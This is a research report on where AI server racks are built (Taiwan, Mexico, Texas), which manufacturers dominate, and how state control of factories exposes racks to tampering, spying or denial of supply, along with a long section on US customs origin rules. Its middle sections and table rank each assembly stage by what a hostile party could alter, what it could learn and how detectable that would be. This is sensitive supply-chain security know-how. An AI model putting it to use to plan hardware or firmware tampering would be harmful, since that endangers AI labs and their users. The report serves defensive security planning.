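# Where AI servers are assembled and how location and ownership expose them to state interference

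## AI servers, the companies that build them and the threat from states

An AI server is a computer built to train and run artificial intelligence models. It differs from an ordinary server mainly in its processors, which carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, need very large numbers of these servers and mostly rely on other companies to build them. A small group of Taiwanese manufacturers builds them in Taiwan, Mexico and, increasingly, Texas. Taiwanese firms began shifting investment away from China in the early 2010s, and in 2018 and 2019 they started moving production back to Taiwan in earnest.

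Whoever controls a factory has access to the servers before their users do. A government can gain some of that control if the factory is on its territory, where its laws and police apply, or if it has influence over the company that owns the factory. Either can help a state spy on an AI lab, sabotage its work or restrict its supply of servers. A rack's exposure depends on who built it, where they built it, and how much effort a state would put into reaching it.

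### A rack of 72 GPUs

A server is a computer that many users share over a network, usually without its own screen or keyboard. Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026) use roughly this definition in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter*, written for the market research firm IDC. A GPU server also contains graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that engineers first designed to draw images and later used for AI, because both need the same kind of parallel arithmetic. These chips are expensive. According to IDC, the average GPU server sold for nearly $170,200 in the second quarter of 2026, compared with nearly $13,000 for a server without GPUs.

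Large customers buy GPU servers by the rack, a tall cabinet that holds servers in stacked trays together with switches, power supplies and cooling. Nvidia is the leading designer of GPUs for AI, and *Hardware*, part of its documentation for the DGX GB200 system, lists the contents of one such rack. Eighteen compute trays each hold two general-purpose processors (CPUs) and four GPUs, for a total of 72 GPUs. Each compute tray runs its own operating system, so each is a separate server. Nine more trays contain switches, and copper cables at the back of the rack connect them to the compute trays. Power shelves convert the building's supply to direct current at about 50 volts and feed it along a metal bar, while pipes carry liquid to cold plates on the processors. The whole rack draws about 120 kilowatts. In the newer GB300 version, according to Nvidia's *System Hardware & Components*, the links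 between trays let all 72 GPUs function as a single unit.

The rack also contains a second, less visible set of computers called management controllers (BMCs). These small, separate computers on the server boards can monitor, restart and update the servers remotely. Nvidia's parts list implies that one rack has 63 of them: one in each compute tray, two more on each compute tray's network processors, and one in each switch tray. Two switches at the top of the rack connect them to a management network. Each controller runs firmware, which is low-level software that is stored on a component and runs before and beneath the operating system. A buyer who inspects only the operating system could therefore miss a change to the firmware.

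States have reason to care about such a rack because it holds model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). Besides the weights, the thief would need only computing power and the model's architecture, which might be deduced from the weights. According to RAND, frontier models at that time took up terabytes of storage. The data drives in a single GB200 compute tray hold about 15 terabytes, so one of the eighteen trays may have room for a whole model of that size.

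A lab can encrypt a model's weights on a drive or in transit across a network, but the GPU needs them decrypted to run the model. It has to multiply the weights by incoming data, and multiplying weights scrambled by ordinary encryption gives meaningless results. The decrypted weights therefore sit in the GPU's memory while it computes. For this reason, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft security standard for AI labs, calls for tamper protection around the compute cores and memory. It also points to gaps in current chips. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200, memory isolation and code checking depend on a protected area of the CPU, not on the GPU itself. Commercial threat models also exclude physical attacks, such as tampering by someone who opens the machine at the factory.

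### The companies between the chip and the lab

Several companies with different roles contribute to each rack of AI servers. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the processors. Contract manufacturers build hardware that other companies sell or use under their own names, and those that also do much of the design are called original design manufacturers (ODMs). Brands such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo sell servers under their own labels. Hyperscalers are cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, that buy servers by the hundred thousand, often directly from an ODM. Google and Amazon also design AI chips for their own clouds, the TPU and Trainium respectively.

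In *Taiwan firms key to nearshoring and reshoring to support AI boom*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Kelly writes that Taiwanese firms moved from contract work into design during the 1990s. According to Kelly, Taiwan's original design manufacturers make 80 to 90 percent of the world's servers and notebooks. The largest is Foxconn, formally Hon Hai Precision Industry, which also assembles Apple's iPhones. Quanta and Wistron come next in AI servers. Wistron's subsidiary Wiwynn specialises in machines for cloud companies. Inventec and Pegatron also make servers and have announced AI server plants in Texas.

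The most recent figure for Foxconn's share of the world AI server market is about 40 percent, which its chairman, Young Liu, gave CNBC in October 2026. Liu expected the share to reach around 45 percent in 2027 and 50 percent within a few years, according to a Chinese-language account of the interview, 凤凰网's *富士康董事长刘扬伟：要拿下50%AI服务器市场，产能已被预订一空* (2026). Customers had already booked all of Foxconn's capacity for at least the next year and a half. Liu has an interest in giving a high figure, and it is unclear whether his counts servers or revenue, but a broker's estimate is also consistent with a large share for Foxconn. KGI's *Robust training & agentic AI demand to drive power, thermal, & optical* (2026) puts the combined share of Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron at 80 to 90 percent of demand for Nvidia's racks. KGI expects shipments of 65,000 to 70,000 of those racks in 2026, up from 25,000 in 2025.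 At 72 GPUs each, that is almost five million GPUs in a year.

The table shows which companies build which racks, according to KGI, and their total revenue, according to the news site t.media. Foxconn's revenue includes its phone business. Wistron's is consolidated, so it should already include Wiwynn's.

| Company | Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | AI racks it assembles, by KGI's account |
|---|---|---|
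| Foxconn (Hon Hai) | $66.4 billion | Nvidia racks; Google TPU racks |
| Wistron | $26.5 billion | Nvidia racks |
| Quanta | $25.3 billion | Nvidia racks; Google TPU racks |
| Wiwynn | $8.7 billion | Amazon Trainium racks; AMD racks, mainly for Meta |
| Inventec | $6.3 billion | None named |

AI systems now bring in most of the revenue at some of these companies. Visible Alpha (2026), a unit of S&P Global, estimates that servers make up about 84 percent of Quanta's revenue and that AI systems make up about 80 percent of its server revenue. On those figures, AI systems account for about two thirds of Quanta's total revenue.

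Statistics on server brands can hide this concentration. IDC counts sales by the company that sells the machine. On that basis, ODMs selling directly to users took 53.9 percent of server revenue in the second quarter of 2026, down from 60.6 percent a year earlier, while Dell took 13.4 percent, Supermicro 6.1 percent and Lenovo 5.1 percent. KGI names Dell, along with Oracle and Microsoft, as a major customer for the Nvidia racks that Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble, so a rack built by a Taiwanese company can be counted as a Dell sale. The fall in the ODM share therefore does not show that Taiwanese manufacturers are building a smaller share of servers. A server's brand is also a poor guide to its design. Lenovo Press' *Lenovo NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Rack Scale AI* describes a Lenovo product with the same 18 compute trays and 9 switch trays as Nvidia's own rack.

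The distinction between chip designers and server makers may also be fading. Tom's Hardware reported that J.P. Morgan analysts expected Nvidia to start supplying complete compute trays with its Vera Rubin generation, instead of chips and boards that others build into servers. The outlet guessed that Foxconn would be the main builder, followed by Quanta and Wistron. The same companies would still do the assembly, but Nvidia would choose among them.

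### How labs come by their machines

A lab often rents its computers from a cloud provider, and the provider or its supplier has already chosen the factory. The lab is then exposed to any state interference with that factory. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates; NVL72 Output Value to Exceed US$710 Billion* (2026) estimates that the five largest North American cloud companies will buy about 60 percent of Nvidia's rack-scale systems in 2026, down from about 70 percent in 2025. Oracle was getting its Nvidia racks mainly through Foxconn in 2025, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Near 88% in FY2Q26 Data Center Revenue with GB Racks Ramping* (2025). A lab renting those racks would depend on Foxconn's plants without having dealt with Foxconn.

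TrendForce reports that Google has guaranteed lease payments of up to $44 billion for data centres that Anthropic uses, and in return secures Anthropic as a major customer for its TPUs. According to KGI, Foxconn and Quanta build Google's TPU racks. Anthropic's work on TPUs therefore probably runs on machines from whichever of the two companies Google chose.

OpenAI is leasing 8 gigawatts of computing capacity at a campus in Ohio that another company, SB Energy, will build, own and operate, with Nvidia as the only supplier of computing hardware. The three big assemblers of Nvidia racks are the most likely builders, but their market share can't show which plant built a particular rack. OpenAI has also pursued a more direct arrangement. Liu said in November 2025 that Foxconn was preparing a deep partnership with OpenAI, DIGITIMES reported, after a private meeting with OpenAI's chief executive,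 Sam Altman, in Taiwan the year before. A lab that deals directly with its manufacturer can ask where and how the work is done, while a lab that leases capacity has to ask the company it leases from.

### Tampering, collection and denial

A state can interfere with a rack before delivery by tampering with the hardware, collecting information from the maker, or denying supply by stopping or delaying it. For example, an intelligence service could get a plant to ship boards with modified firmware. A state could obtain a manufacturer's order book and learn how many racks a lab is about to receive. A government could also block exports of finished racks during a dispute. The opportunities for interference depend on the stage of production, such as soldering a board or testing a finished rack, and on whether the government has legal power over the plant or works through an agent inside it.

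Criminals could attempt some of this, but hardware being manufactured is mainly a target for states. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on the theft of research ideas, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) had experts rate ways of attacking an AI company. The experts thought attackers of every skill level could exploit the software supply chain. They judged the hardware supply chain much harder for the weakest attackers to compromise, because doing so takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-term presence. A government may have all three when a plant is in its own country.

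Those ratings use the scale from RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report sorts attackers into five classes by resources and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each as the protection needed to stop the matching class.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
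| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state groups, in standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL5-class operations have a hundred times the budget of SL4-class ones. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers could each run more than 100 SL4-class operations a year, whereas the SL5 class covers only the few operations they care about most. So whether a rack needs SL5 protection depends partly on whether its owner's models would be among those few targets.

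RAND counted supply chain attacks among nine categories of threat, but its analysis supports only limited conclusions about factories. The experts' views on supply chain attacks varied widely, and across all kinds of attack they agreed less about the strongest attackers than about the weak ones. The analysis also mostly assumed a foreign state trying to steal weights in secret. RAND warned that a lab would have a much harder time in a country whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. The same reasoning applies to a plant, because a government that can send inspectors or issue orders may not need to break in.

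Thiergart and colleagues started from the SL5 attacker when they wrote their draft standard. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI labs and government specialists, published the draft in March 2026. Its threat model is an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and use access that a state has built up over decades. The authors mainly have in mind a lab close to fully automating AI research, since rival states would then have strong reasons to take its models or to stop it from having them.

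The draft is broader than RAND's report, which covered only theft. It also covers integrity, meaning that nobody has altered a lab's systems, and availability, meaning that the systems work when the lab needs them. Tampering and collection fit easily into this scheme. Denial fits less well, because the standard protects assets that a lab already holds, while a blocked export stops new machines from reaching the lab.

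The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It started with the measures that take longest to arrange, including hardware procurement and supplier checks, because labs cannot add them at short notice. Racks that labs order now may still be running by then, and a later policy cannot change which factory assembled them.

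## The stages of building a rack and the access each one gives

Several factories have usually worked on a rack before it reaches a data centre, and each handles different parts of it. Server makers describe this work with a scale of levels from 1 to 12. *Server Manufacturing Levels*, a guide from the Taiwanese server manufacturer GIGABYTE, explains the four that matter most here. Level 6 (L6) produces a chassis with its main circuit board, level 10 a complete server, level 11 a working rack and level 12 a group of connected racks. GIGABYTE notes that the scope of each level varies between manufacturers and projects, so a buyer who learns that a plant "does L10" still has to ask what work happens there.

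### Board assembly (L6)

A GPU arrives at the board assembly plant as a finished package. In Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of rack, each package contains two large pieces of silicon and eight stacks of memory (Chu, Patel and Nishball, *Vera Rubin*, SemiAnalysis, 2026). The plant also receives bare circuit boards, connectors and many smaller chips, including management controllers. Machines place the parts on the boards and solder them. Workers then fit each board into a chassis (the chassis without the board is roughly level 5) and switch it on for the first time. A board needs some firmware to start, so the plant either loads a first version beforehand or receives chips that already contain it.

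At this point an ordinary server still lacks its processors, memory, drives and network cards, among other parts, according to the American rack builder AMAX. But Nvidia's boards for AI racks already carry their main processors. One Vera Rubin board holds two GPUs and a CPU, so the board assembly plant handles the most valuable chips in the rack.

A hostile party in control of this stage could alter the board, replace a chip with a modified one or add a part that isn't in the design. In a 2020 white paper, *The Next Security Frontier*, Intel and the bank Goldman Sachs warned that some board layouts make it easy to substitute or add a component without the customer's knowledge. This would be difficult on an AI server board. The switch boards in a Vera Rubin rack have 32 layers, and the signals that cross them tolerate very little loss, so a careless change would probably show up as a fault.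 The attacker would need engineers who know the design and enough control of the production line to keep the change out of the plant's records. A government that can give orders to the plant's managers is much more likely to manage this than a single agent on the line.

An observer at the plant could also learn how the boards work and how many of them customers have ordered, before the racks exist.

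Besides the power-on test, plants check this work with optical inspection, in which cameras and software look for defects. NVIDIA says that Pegatron and Inventec now train their inspection systems on AI-generated pictures of defects. Optical inspection can find a missing or crooked part, but it is less likely to catch a substitute chip that looks right. It also gives the buyer little protection if the plant's managers are working with the attacker, because the plant runs the inspection.

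### Server assembly (L10)

In server assembly, workers turn the chassis into a computer that can run on its own. They add whichever processors, memory, drives and network cards the board lacks. They may also load the BIOS (the firmware that starts the main processors), firmware for the management controller and an operating system. The plant then checks that the server starts, detects all its parts and reports the right firmware versions. The final test, called burn-in, runs the processors, memory and power system under heavy load for a long period to expose early failures.

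Tampering is easier here than in board assembly because many of the parts plug in. Someone could swap a part for a modified one of the same model, or the part could arrive already modified. For example, Intel and Goldman Sachs describe someone replacing the firmware on a solid-state drive before the server maker installs it. They also point out that a factory fire or other disruption may force manufacturers to substitute parts to deliver on time. An unexpected part may therefore have an innocent explanation, which makes malicious parts harder to spot.

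A spy with access to the plant's records would learn which components and firmware versions a customer's servers contain. That information could help a state prepare a later attack over the network, even if nobody at the plant had altered anything.

The tests at this stage would catch a crude substitution, such as a drive of the wrong model. They would be less reliable against modified firmware, because an ordinary version check reads the number that a component reports, and modified firmware can report the expected one.

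### Rack integration (L11) and multi-rack testing (L12)

Complete servers arrive at the rack integration plant along with switches, power equipment, cables and the pipes that carry coolant. Workers mount everything in the rack, connect and label the cables, and set up the management network. They also make sure the firmware versions on different devices match. Flex, an American contract manufacturer, says it configures BIOS and management controller firmware, network addresses, operating systems and software images for its customers. The plant then tests the rack as one machine, including its power supply and the flow and pressure of its coolant.

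At level 12, engineers connect several racks and test them together. They measure network speed and delay, check that the GPUs can exchange data, and may run workloads the customer has chosen. Some manufacturers do this before delivery. Supermicro, for example, offers to install and test the customer's own software on a cluster at its factory. Very large clusters can only be fully assembled at the data centre, where the manufacturer's technicians may still be involved.

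People at these stages can change firmware, network settings and software on a complete machine, and they need less specialised skill than someone altering a circuit board. They also see more of the customer's plans. AMAX's *Rack Integration Services* offers a document for each rack with its layout, serial numbers, photographs and the start and end points of every cable. Customers need this record for maintenance, but a copy would show a spy how the system is laid out and connected. Model weights should be safe from this kind of access, because a lab doesn't need to load them until the rack is in its data centre.

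Attackers may also try to slow an AI system down or make its output unreliable, as Smith and Ingram (2025) note in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*. A long stress test should catch a constant slowdown but would miss one that began after delivery.

### How Wiwynn divides the work

Wiwynn's chart *Supply Chain Topology* shows how far apart these stages can be. Wiwynn assembles boards and chassis in Tainan, Taiwan, and Johor Bahru, Malaysia. It ships them by air or sea to Mexico, Czechia or another site in Johor Bahru, where workers build the servers and racks. Key components go straight to those regional plants. A rack from Mexico may therefore contain a board from Taiwan and processors that never passed through Wiwynn's Taiwanese plant, while a rack from Johor Bahru may have gone through every stage in that city.

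The chart omits Wiwynn's newest location, in El Paso, Texas. The company says the plant began production by the end of 2025, and it held the official opening in September 2026. According to *Why Wiwynn chose El Paso for its first US plant* (Lee, 2026), Wiwynn's chief manufacturing officer said the company chose the city because its plant in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, less than an hour away, could provide support. Wiwynn could easily split work on a single rack across the border.

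Wiwynn's *2026 Annual Report* shows that one unnamed supplier, which customers had designated, accounted for a third of the company's purchases in 2025, up from 12 percent in 2024. Wiwynn's parent company, Wistron, supplied another 8 percent. A customer worried about tampering therefore has to look beyond Wiwynn's own plants, though it may already know a supplier it designated itself.

According to the annual report, Wiwynn had about 14,100 production workers in March 2026, up from 8,000 in 2024, and average tenure across the whole company was 2.3 years. A state that wanted to place an agent on the production line would have had thousands of recent vacancies to try for. Robots may reduce this opportunity somewhat. Wiwynn is introducing them at its El Paso plant and its third Mexican plant, as Lee reports in *Wiwynn brings cobots to L10 server assembly* (2026).

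### What Vera Rubin changes

Vera Rubin racks are now shipping. ASUS, one of the sellers, planned to increase its shipments in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *ASUS Plans Q4 Shipment Ramp for NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Racks* (2026). The racks' design moves much of the work to earlier stages and to fewer companies.

In the previous generation, Blackwell, Nvidia supplied the board that carried the GPUs and CPUs, and customers and ODMs designed much of the front half of the compute tray. In Vera Rubin, Nvidia fixes nearly the whole layout. Two processor boards plug into one side of a central circuit board, and the networking, power and management modules plug into the other. Chu and colleagues write that customers can replace only the power module, the management modules and BlueField-4, a network processor. Any replacement must fit Nvidia's dimensions. The new tray also eliminates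 the internal cables that workers often damaged during assembly. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the assembly time for a tray had fallen from two hours to five minutes.

Accounts differ on who does that assembly. J.P. Morgan forecast that Nvidia would supply complete trays. Under that arrangement, the ODMs would still build the racks and add their own management software. Tom's Hardware classed the older Blackwell boards as level 7 or 8 and the new trays as level 10, and estimated that the trays make up about 90 percent of a server's cost. TrendForce (2025) reported that Wistron played down the change in November 2025 and said it continued to handle the work.

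Chu and colleagues, writing three months later, describe a more mixed arrangement. Wistron and Foxconn make most of the boards. Only Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron can assemble the trays automatically, so smaller manufacturers get trays from one of these three or assemble them by hand. Many companies then build the racks. On either account, the company that delivers a rack may not have assembled its servers. For example, Wiwynn, which NVIDIA lists among the builders of Vera Rubin systems, could deliver a rack whose trays came from Wistron.

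With this concentration, interference at one plant could affect more racks, but buyers also have fewer plants to check. Wistron's new plant in Texas already mass-produces boards for the GB300, the last Blackwell version, and will make Vera Rubin products later (Lee, 2026, *Wistron opens first US mass-production plant*). Board assembly for Nvidia's racks therefore no longer happens only in Asia.

A tray that takes five minutes to assemble gives a worker less time to interfere with it, but the new design makes earlier tampering harder to see. The plant used to wait until server assembly to attach the metal cold plates that cool the processors. It now attaches them during board assembly, right after soldering, and each plate covers a whole processor board. Workers at the next stage slot in modules that are already covered, and anyone who wants to inspect a board must first remove its cold plate.

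Standardisation should also help inspectors. Vera Rubin comes in a single rack configuration, whereas the GB200 came in two, so a buyer can look for differences between boards from different plants. Nvidia also opened the architecture to the industry in October 2026, as Gibson (2026) reported in *Nvidia opens Vera Rubin architecture to help scale AI factories*. A buyer can check a rack against the published designs, though an attacker has the same access to them.

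### Firmware and the management controller

Firmware differs from the rest of the hardware because several plants may write it in turn. A board assembly plant may load a first version, a server plant may install the customer's version, and a rack plant may change it again so that all the devices match. Rewriting can remove a malicious version installed earlier, but it also gives the last plant control over what the customer receives.

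Rewriting all of a server's firmware is hard because drives, network cards and other active components have their own processors and firmware. Updating the BIOS, for example, does not necessarily replace the code on a drive. Intel and Goldman Sachs warn that the firmware on these components can read and change sensitive data.

Management controllers are especially attractive targets because they can control the servers remotely. In Vera Rubin, the BlueField-4 module has its own management controller and drive, separate from the modules that manage the tray. Chu and colleagues expect most hyperscalers to replace BlueField-4 with their own hardware, and hyperscalers usually design their own management modules too. That gives them more control over the firmware but adds another supplier whose plant they need to check. Smaller cloud companies will mostly use Nvidia's standard module.

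Open-source firmware is easier to check. Wiwynn uses OpenBMC, management controller firmware whose code anyone can read. A customer can search the code for hidden functions and build its own copy, but it still has to confirm that the firmware on the chip matches that copy, since a plant could load something else.

One way to confirm this is attestation, in which a component uses a secret key to sign a report of the firmware it is running. The customer checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer. A Vera Rubin tray includes a trusted platform module, a security chip that can support such checks. Attestation is stronger evidence than an ordinary version number because an attacker without the key can't easily forge the report. However, as Intel and Goldman Sachs acknowledge, it covers only components that have this capability. A part secretly added to a board will not produce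 such a report.

### Comparing board assembly with final assembly

Board assembly gives the deepest access. The circuit board itself is easiest to change at this stage, and reinstalling software does not undo the change. Later stages cover the board, and their tests mainly check whether the machine works, so a board that works normally but also does something harmful could pass all of them. Intel and Goldman Sachs add that customers can realistically examine only a small share of the systems they receive, and that the results of those checks may arrive after the other systems are in use.

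A state that wants to cut off supply also has reason to focus on boards. If Wistron or Foxconn stopped making them, rack builders in several countries would soon run short. More companies integrate racks, but they aren't easy to replace either, because their plants need liquid cooling and a lot of power. A Vera Rubin rack draws 180 to 220 kilowatts, so a plant testing 100 at once would need around 20 megawatts. Wiwynn has been securing power for its rack plants through 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* puts the price of one rack at up to $8.8 million, so a government that stopped finished racks from leaving would also hold up very expensive goods.

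Targeting a particular lab is harder at the board stage. Nvidia's standard processor boards can go to any of its customers, and the workers who make them may not know which. An attacker might have to modify thousands of boards to reach the right lab, and each modified board would increase the chance of discovery. This protection is weaker for custom hardware, because the manufacturer of boards built to a hyperscaler's own design knows the buyer from the start. Three customers accounted for 78 percent of Wiwynn's sales in 2025.

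An attacker can most easily pick a target during rack integration, because the staff know who is buying the rack and usually where it is going. Changing firmware or settings on a single rack takes less skill than modifying a circuit board, and there may be no further factory test to expose the change. Someone who only wants information can copy the rack's records and leave no trace on the hardware.

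Board assembly therefore matters more than final assembly for altered hardware, but not for spying on a lab's plans. Firmware is more convenient to attack at final assembly, but the buyer can repair more of that damage when the rack arrives by reloading firmware from trusted copies, replacing passwords and reinstalling software. An altered board has to be found and replaced. A buyer that can secure only one stage should usually choose board assembly and assume that the firmware on a delivered rack needs checking.

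The table orders the stages by depth of access. The difficulty ratings are rough judgements and assume an agent without help from the plant's managers. A government that controls the plant would find every stage easier.

| Stage | What a hostile party could alter | What it could learn | Difficulty | Likely detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board assembly (L6) | Circuit boards, soldered chips, early firmware | Board designs, order volumes | High | Electrical tests catch careless changes; careful ones may need physical examination |
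| Server assembly (L10) | Plug-in parts and their firmware | Exact components and firmware versions | Medium | Component checks catch wrong models; attestation catches some modified firmware |
| Rack integration (L11) | Firmware, network settings, software | Buyer, rack layout, serial numbers, often destination | Low to medium | The buyer's own firmware checks on arrival; copied records leave little trace |
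| Multi-rack testing (L12) | Software and settings across many racks | Cluster design, performance, test workloads | Low at a factory; higher at a guarded data centre | Comparison with approved settings; reinstallation removes many changes |

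## Tracing where a rack was built

An outsider can often find out where a manufacturer builds most of its racks, but seldom where it built a particular one, because customs statistics, shipping records and company filings cover whole plants and countries rather than individual racks. A buyer can find out more by using the contract to require the manufacturer to share the records it should have for each machine. Outsiders and buyers can both easily mistake the country a rack was shipped from for the country where all the work was done.

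### What the customs code covers

Customs authorities sort traded goods by numbered codes, whose first six digits mean the same thing in most countries. Most AI servers enter the United States as "processing units" under code 8471.50 of the Harmonized Tariff Schedule (HTS), the official US list of these codes. Imports under HTS 8471.50 rose from about $37 billion in 2023 to about $165 billion in 2025, according to US Census Bureau data. AI servers probably account for most of the increase, but the code also covers other computers.

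The full ten-digit code doesn't separate AI servers from other computers either. Nvidia's GB300 rack falls under 8471.50.0150, as do the gaming PCs from Canada in U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification, country of origin, and eligibility* (2026) and the machine in the agency's *The tariff classification of a data processing server from Poland* (2026). The code also excludes some data centre equipment. When an importer proposed 8471.50.0150 for a rack that mainly stored data, the agency chose a code for storage units instead.

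Press reports often use a broader category, heading 8471, which also includes laptops and accessories. Opportimes (2026) puts US imports under the whole heading at $251 billion in 2025, with $89.9 billion from Mexico and $85.5 billion from Taiwan. Together, the Mexico and Taiwan figures exceed the $165 billion imported from all countries under 8471.50, so they can't cover servers alone. The government's monthly summary, *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, July 2026* (U.S. Census Bureau and U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026), is no more precise, since its relevant lines are "computers" and "computer accessories".

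Dollar values are also a poor guide to how many machines a country makes. At IDC's average prices, ten GPU servers add as much to a country's exports as 130 ordinary ones. The number of processing units that the United States imported from Mexico fell by 9 percent between 2019 and 2025, while the average value of each rose three and a half times, according to CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026). CCIA, a technology industry association, was arguing against tariffs on servers, but it took the numbers from the Census Bureau. But if customs records a rack as one unit, a factory that switches from shipping 18 separate servers to shipping one rack will seem, by unit count, to have cut its output.

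### Market shares that imply different totals

*Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* (Mexico News Daily, 2026) summarises the most widely reported figures for 2026, which come from the Mexican bank Banamex. In the first half of the year, Taiwan sold the United States $72.2 billion of servers and had 36 percent of the import market. Mexico sold $60.4 billion and had 34.5 percent. Mexico's monthly sales overtook Taiwan's in May, and its share for the second quarter was nearly 40 percent. China's share of US computer equipment purchases had fallen to 2 percent, excluding Chinese parts inside machines from other countries.

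These dollar values and shares don't fit together. If $72.2 billion is 36 percent of the market, the market totals about $201 billion, but if $60.4 billion is 34.5 percent, it totals about $175 billion. Rounding would change either total by only a few billion dollars. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) gives a third total, $143.2 billion of computer processing units imported into the United States in the same six months. The table shows the two countries' shares under each total.

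| Basis for the total | Total US imports | Taiwan's share | Mexico's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's value and reported share | $201 billion | 36% | 30% |
| Mexico's value and reported share | $175 billion | 41% | 34.5% |
| Hsiao's figure for processing units | $143 billion | 50% | 42% |

A likely explanation is that the shares cover a broader group of products than the dollar values do. Estimates of how much of the market depends on Taiwan therefore range from 36 to 50 percent. Taiwan is ahead of Mexico on all three measures, and together they supply at least two thirds of the imports.

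Sources also disagree about which months a figure covers. *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* (2026), a post on a trade law blog, gives sales of $46.9 billion for Mexico and $53.5 billion for Taiwan in the first seven months of 2026. Channel Insider's *Taiwanese Server Makers Turn Mexico Into a Major US AI Hub* (2026) gives the same $46.9 billion for the first five months. Five months is more plausible, since Mexico's sales had reached $60.4 billion by the end of June.

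### How customs decides where a server comes from

A product's country of origin is the country where customs law treats it as having been made, which may not be where most of it was made. When parts come from several countries, the origin under US law is the last country where they underwent a "substantial transformation", meaning they were turned into a new article with a different name, character or use. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (2019) says it weighs all the circumstances case by case, so no fixed percentage of value or number of assembly steps determines origin.

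U.S. Customs and Border Protection applied this test to an AI rack in *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026). Pegatron's Texas subsidiary had asked about a GB300 rack that it planned to import from Mexico. Server assembly took place in Taiwan, and the 18 compute trays arrived in Mexico as finished products. Workers in Mexico did the rack integration. They put the trays in a rack with the cooling pipes, added the power module and network switch, ran the cables, and tested and packed the result. The agency decided that the trays gave the rack its character and that the work in Mexico didn't transform them. It therefore treated the rack as a product of Taiwan for special tariffs, such as those on Chinese goods under Section 301 of US trade law.

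Another importer could contest that reasoning. According to KPMG (2023), the US Court of International Trade rejected a component-by-component approach in 2023, particularly one based only on whether the essential component has been transformed. The Pegatron decision depends heavily on one kind of component, the compute tray. It also applies only to the facts Pegatron supplied, so a rack whose trays were assembled in Mexico from separate boards could have a different origin.

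Soldering can determine a circuit board's country of origin. U.S. Customs and Border Protection ruled that a computer motherboard originated in the Philippines because workers there had soldered the parts to the board. The agency held that soldering had transformed even the processor. A board's declared origin is therefore fairly good evidence of where it was assembled, but a rack's declared origin may be no evidence of where workers put the rack together.

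### Why a Taiwanese rack can count as North American

The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since 2020, has separate origin rules to decide which goods get its tariff benefits. The ordinary US duty on servers is zero, but qualifying for those benefits can still save a manufacturer money. In 2025, for example, the United States put a 25 percent tariff on Mexican goods that didn't comply with the agreement.

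The Atlantic Council's *Mexico can turn USMCA pressure into an industrial opportunity* (2026) explains that these rules are lenient for servers. Cars need 75 percent regional content by value, but servers have no such requirement and usually qualify if their imported parts have different customs codes from the finished machine. A server built in Mexico from an imported motherboard, memory, power supply and chassis therefore qualifies even if every part came from China. The main exceptions are imported parts that are already complete computers, such as laptops or desktops.

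Pegatron's rack failed the test because the trays and the finished rack both have code 8471.50. It still qualified because the agreement lists products that count as North American whenever they enter the United States from Mexico or Canada, and processing units under 8471.50 are on that list. The wording that U.S. Customs and Border Protection quotes doesn't require any work on them in Mexico. An importer had earlier asked about Chinese-made computers that, by the agency's description, workers at a Mexican facility would only sort, pack and ship. The agency found that goods with no processing in North America failed the ordinary rules, and then turned to the same list.

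So one rack can be Taiwanese for one purpose and North American for another. This has confused customs officials too. U.S. Customs and Border Protection had to reopen a ruling that exempted a server cabinet with Chinese parts from Section 301 tariffs. The agency had first judged the cabinet's origin by the rules of NAFTA, the agreement that USMCA replaced, without considering whether work in Mexico had transformed the parts.

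Origin labels on goods from Mexico and Canada follow a separate set of rules, which also rely on changes of customs code. Where no change has occurred, origin may depend on the material that gives the product its essential character. Under the regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile, only materials whose codes fail the test are considered. For a rack like Pegatron's, the deciding material would probably be the Taiwanese trays. A server assembled in Mexico from separate parts is more likely to qualify for a "made in Mexico" label, wherever its boards came from.

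These rules may change. Lee (2026) reports in *US-Mexico trade talks put AI servers in focus* that the United States is pressing Mexico to tighten them for AI hardware. A buyer comparing racks from different years should check which rules applied to each.

### Mexican content of 3 to 7 percent

Because the rules don't measure value, a server can count as Mexican with very little Mexican content. The usual estimate of 3 to 7 percent came from Fernando Alba, deputy economy minister of the state of Chihuahua. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico in Numbers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Alba described this as a level Mexico could realistically hope to reach under current conditions. The comparable figure for cars was 39 percent.

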